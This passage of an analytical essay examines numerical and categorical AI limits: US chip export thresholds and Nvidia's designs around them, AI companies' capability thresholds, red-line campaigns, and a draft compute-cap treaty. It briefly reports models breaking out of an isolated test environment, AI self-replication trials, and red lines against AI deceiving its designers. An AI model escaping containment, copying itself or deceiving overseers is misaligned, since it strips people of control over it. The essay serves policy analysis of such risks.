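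In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added limits on density (the score divided by the chip's area) to stop buyers getting round the rule with many small chips. For a chip as large as the H100, some controls now began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. It was much slower than an H100 at training, but its memory was faster, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model. For China, Nvidia also made a version of its best gaming card that scored about 4,700, below the limit of 4,800 for such cards.

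Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip designers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". Her department did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, under new leadership, and in July the government said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A rule issued in January 2026 then allowed officials to consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, scores about 20,900 and has a memory speed of 6,000. Officials may well have decided which products to allow and then set the thresholds to fit them.

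The thresholds changed repeatedly, and each time Nvidia designed chips that fell just within them, much as navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit. This is a form of compliance, and it would be harmless if the limits were in the right place. Raimondo's warning suggests that she wanted a limit in kind, on chips that are good for AI, and that the thresholds were only a way of describing it. They described it badly because each left out something a buyer could use instead, which is the same incompleteness that makes some red lines easy to get around.

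Between 2023 and 2026 the government changed its view of the sales and raised the score at which it would consider a licence to more than four times the 2022 limit. This was the largest move, but it had little to do with Nvidia's designs, and careful drafting could not have prevented it.

### Company thresholds

The leading AI companies have also set limits for themselves, called capability thresholds. Each is a level of measured or judged ability at which a company has said it will act, usually by adding safeguards. Most describe a kind of ability but use a word of degree to set the limit. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

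The companies have tried hardest to set numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's March 2025 policy set a threshold at two years of average progress in one year, whether observed or projected. The average was based on 2018 to 2024. The company estimated that effective compute, which combines computation with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress in one would mean more than thousandfold growth (35 × 35). OpenAI's "Critical" level, as quoted by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to progress "substantially" faster than historical rates and gives no figure.

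If AI tripled the speed of research everywhere, Anthropic would be over its threshold, OpenAI would be below its own, and Google DeepMind could argue either way. The three companies agree on which kind of ability to worry about, but they don't share a limit, because the ability increases by degrees and they have set different thresholds. They also measure from different years, so even "twice as fast" would mean different things to them.

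Companies have rewritten these policies as models came closer to the thresholds. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it amended the standard to exclude some attacks by insiders. In February 2026 it concluded, partly by asking 16 of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was another of its thresholds. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while others carried on. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

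Some of these changes made the limits stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold on biological and other weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI did the same two months later with its ChatGPT agent. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger has in effect lowered its limit to a safer point, but it has also made the limit harder for outsiders to locate, since it now depends on how confident the company feels.

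In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible if the danger could arrive quickly. But rivals can't observe an expectation, and a company preparing to sell shares has commercial as well as safety reasons to describe its progress as fast.

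METR had looked at the same question with access to internal data, and five days before the filing it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. This outside inspection corrected the company's account, but it could not settle the question for others because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, fearing that it would help competitors.

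### A pause that nobody matched

In August 2026, OpenAI made something closer to a tacit offer to its rivals. It paused part of its reinforcement learning after its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was acting unilaterally but believed other leading companies would act similarly. The episode prompted a long discussion on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page on the forum LessWrong. Segerie called Anthropic's failure to announce even a short pause a defection, and pointed out that Anthropic's policy commits it to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models. He accepted that the policy did not strictly require a pause.

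"No training" would be a limit of zero, as simple as "no gas". OpenAI's pause was more complicated. It lasted two weeks for training on the company's latest models for release, covered the riskier training environments, and left the largest planned run on hold for longer. Some people discussing the pause suspected that OpenAI had needed to stop anyway to repair its systems. A competitor that wanted to reciprocate would have had to work out what OpenAI had stopped and what it had given up by stopping, and could not have verified either.

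The companies can't easily resolve this by talking, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive asked for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Without a waiver, the companies are in much the same position as the NASDAQ dealers, except that the dealers could see each other's quotes, while AI companies see much less of each other's training.

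### Calls for red lines

Scientists and campaigners have tried to name limits in kind that governments could agree on. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and issued a statement with five red lines. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its power and influence, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive its designers or regulators.

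Researchers from the two leading AI countries agreed on the same list, which is encouraging because a shared limit has to stand out to both sides. But several of the lines depend partly on degree. The line on weapons covers systems that "substantially" increase someone's ability to make them, and the line on cyberattacks refers to "serious" financial losses, so a rival could dispute where either threshold lies.

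The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It named no lines itself and left examples to a separate list of questions and answers. Segerie, one of its organisers, said that including any specific line would probably have ended the project, and that even the core team could not agree on the wording.

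Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as habryka, criticized him most forcefully. Habryka was on balance glad about the campaign at first, but complained that none of its red lines was a bright line. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken of ensuring that AI never lowers the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka replied that AI had obviously crossed that line already, if only slightly. On self-replication, he wrote that models kept getting better at the relevant tests and that "I don't see any particular schelling threshold". To show how little the term "red line" conveyed, he made up three bad ones, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population, and said he could not clearly tell them apart from the campaign's examples.

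Segerie conceded that limits on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area, but argued that this was no reason to give up and that people need to create a clear threshold where none exists. He pointed out that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants work with limits such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. They could have set the limit ten times higher or lower, but he thought the important thing was to have one. He wanted a technical body to define each line precisely and update it as the science advanced.

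Both have a point, because they are discussing different problems. Habryka is right that self-replication, as usually measured, offers no point at which rivals would stop without an agreement. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that one openly available model could make a working copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and another in 90 per cent. Segerie, discussing research of this kind, replied that current systems still couldn't replicate at full scale on the internet. Rivals will not coordinate on a line if researchers disagree about whether AI has already crossed it.

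Segerie's aviation example shows that an arbitrary number can work well when one authority sets it and can ground the planes. It is a good answer to the claim that AI limits are impossible, but it doesn't show that governments could keep such a limit without an authority over them. Manheim objected that red lines are useful only if they are enforced. He compared red lines without enforcement to a reservoir manager moving the "do not drink below this line" sign down five feet when the water falls.

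Governments seem unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the EU was still seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, and was backing a proposal from Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for a body to monitor AI safety. In late November the EU was hoping for a global deal after the American midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

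### A draft treaty with numbers

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a proposal based on numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban would begin at 10^23 for further training of existing models.

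Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban slightly below the scale of leading models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, to allow for better algorithms. They chose 10^22 partly because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist wouldn't cross it by accident. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring, which even at full capacity would need two years to reach 10^24.

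Chips can do more operations per second if each operation uses fewer bits, so the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Two governments would be very unlikely to arrive at this kind of rule without discussion.

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This is meant to stop a government accused of a breach from defending itself by disputing the definition.

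Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and give the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. That limit did avoid such disputes, but it led to years of argument about measurements. A better lesson might be to settle in advance how to treat a reading slightly over the limit.

### Choosing a limit without a natural break

One response to the lack of natural breaks in AI progress is for governments to negotiate a numerical limit and verify it, as Scher and colleagues propose. Such limits worked in arms control when the parties had agreed what to count and neither could gain much by cheating before the other noticed. Their draft does well on the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but a hidden centre of that size, working at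 half its maximum speed, would reach 10^24 operations in a little over two days and pass 10^25 within a month. By comparison, a country that hid a few dozen warheads under New START would have gained only a few per cent more warheads. The draft therefore requires governments to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips, which is a much larger task than counting missile silos.

A breach would also be hard to undo. Countries can dismantle surplus warheads in front of inspectors, but Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, points out that nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a model. Barnett adds that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few.

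Barnett recommends setting limits well before the danger, since it may be impossible to know when AI is about to reach a point of no return. A wide margin makes small breaches harmless, so governments can overlook them, as they did with Iran's surplus heavy water. But better algorithms shrink this margin. If a limit is a hundred times lower than the computation needed for a dangerous model, the margin will last about four years when the requirement falls threefold each year, but less than 14 months when it falls sixtyfold. By contrast, a warhead was worth about the same at the end of an arms treaty as at the beginning. The draft tries to slow the erosion by restricting research on better algorithms, which is a limit in kind whose boundaries can also be disputed. A low limit also makes everyone give up more, and governments have usually abandoned arms limits because they came to dislike the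 bargain.

Supporters of red lines prefer to ban whole classes of system or use. This should make agreement easier, as it did with the ban on nuclear tests. But the test ban is hardest to verify for explosions with yields near zero, and a ban on self-improving AI would have a similar weakness, because a company could keep people in charge in name only. Bans on a particular use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, have clearer boundaries, but they don't limit general progress in AI.

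The remaining option is to choose a provisional number and let a regulator revise it, as the AI Act does and as Segerie proposes for red lines. Within one jurisdiction, this is probably the best way to handle improving algorithms, although the Commission's hesitation to revise 10^25 shows that such a power may go unused. Between rivals, each revision would reopen the bargaining, and a number that keeps changing can't build the precedent that the limit of 1,550 warheads had after 15 years.

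Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could restore the old threshold by doing nothing, even as better algorithms made that threshold more permissive every month. If the treaty instead lowered the threshold on an automatic schedule, it would keep falling when the governments did nothing. But they would have to agree in advance on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.
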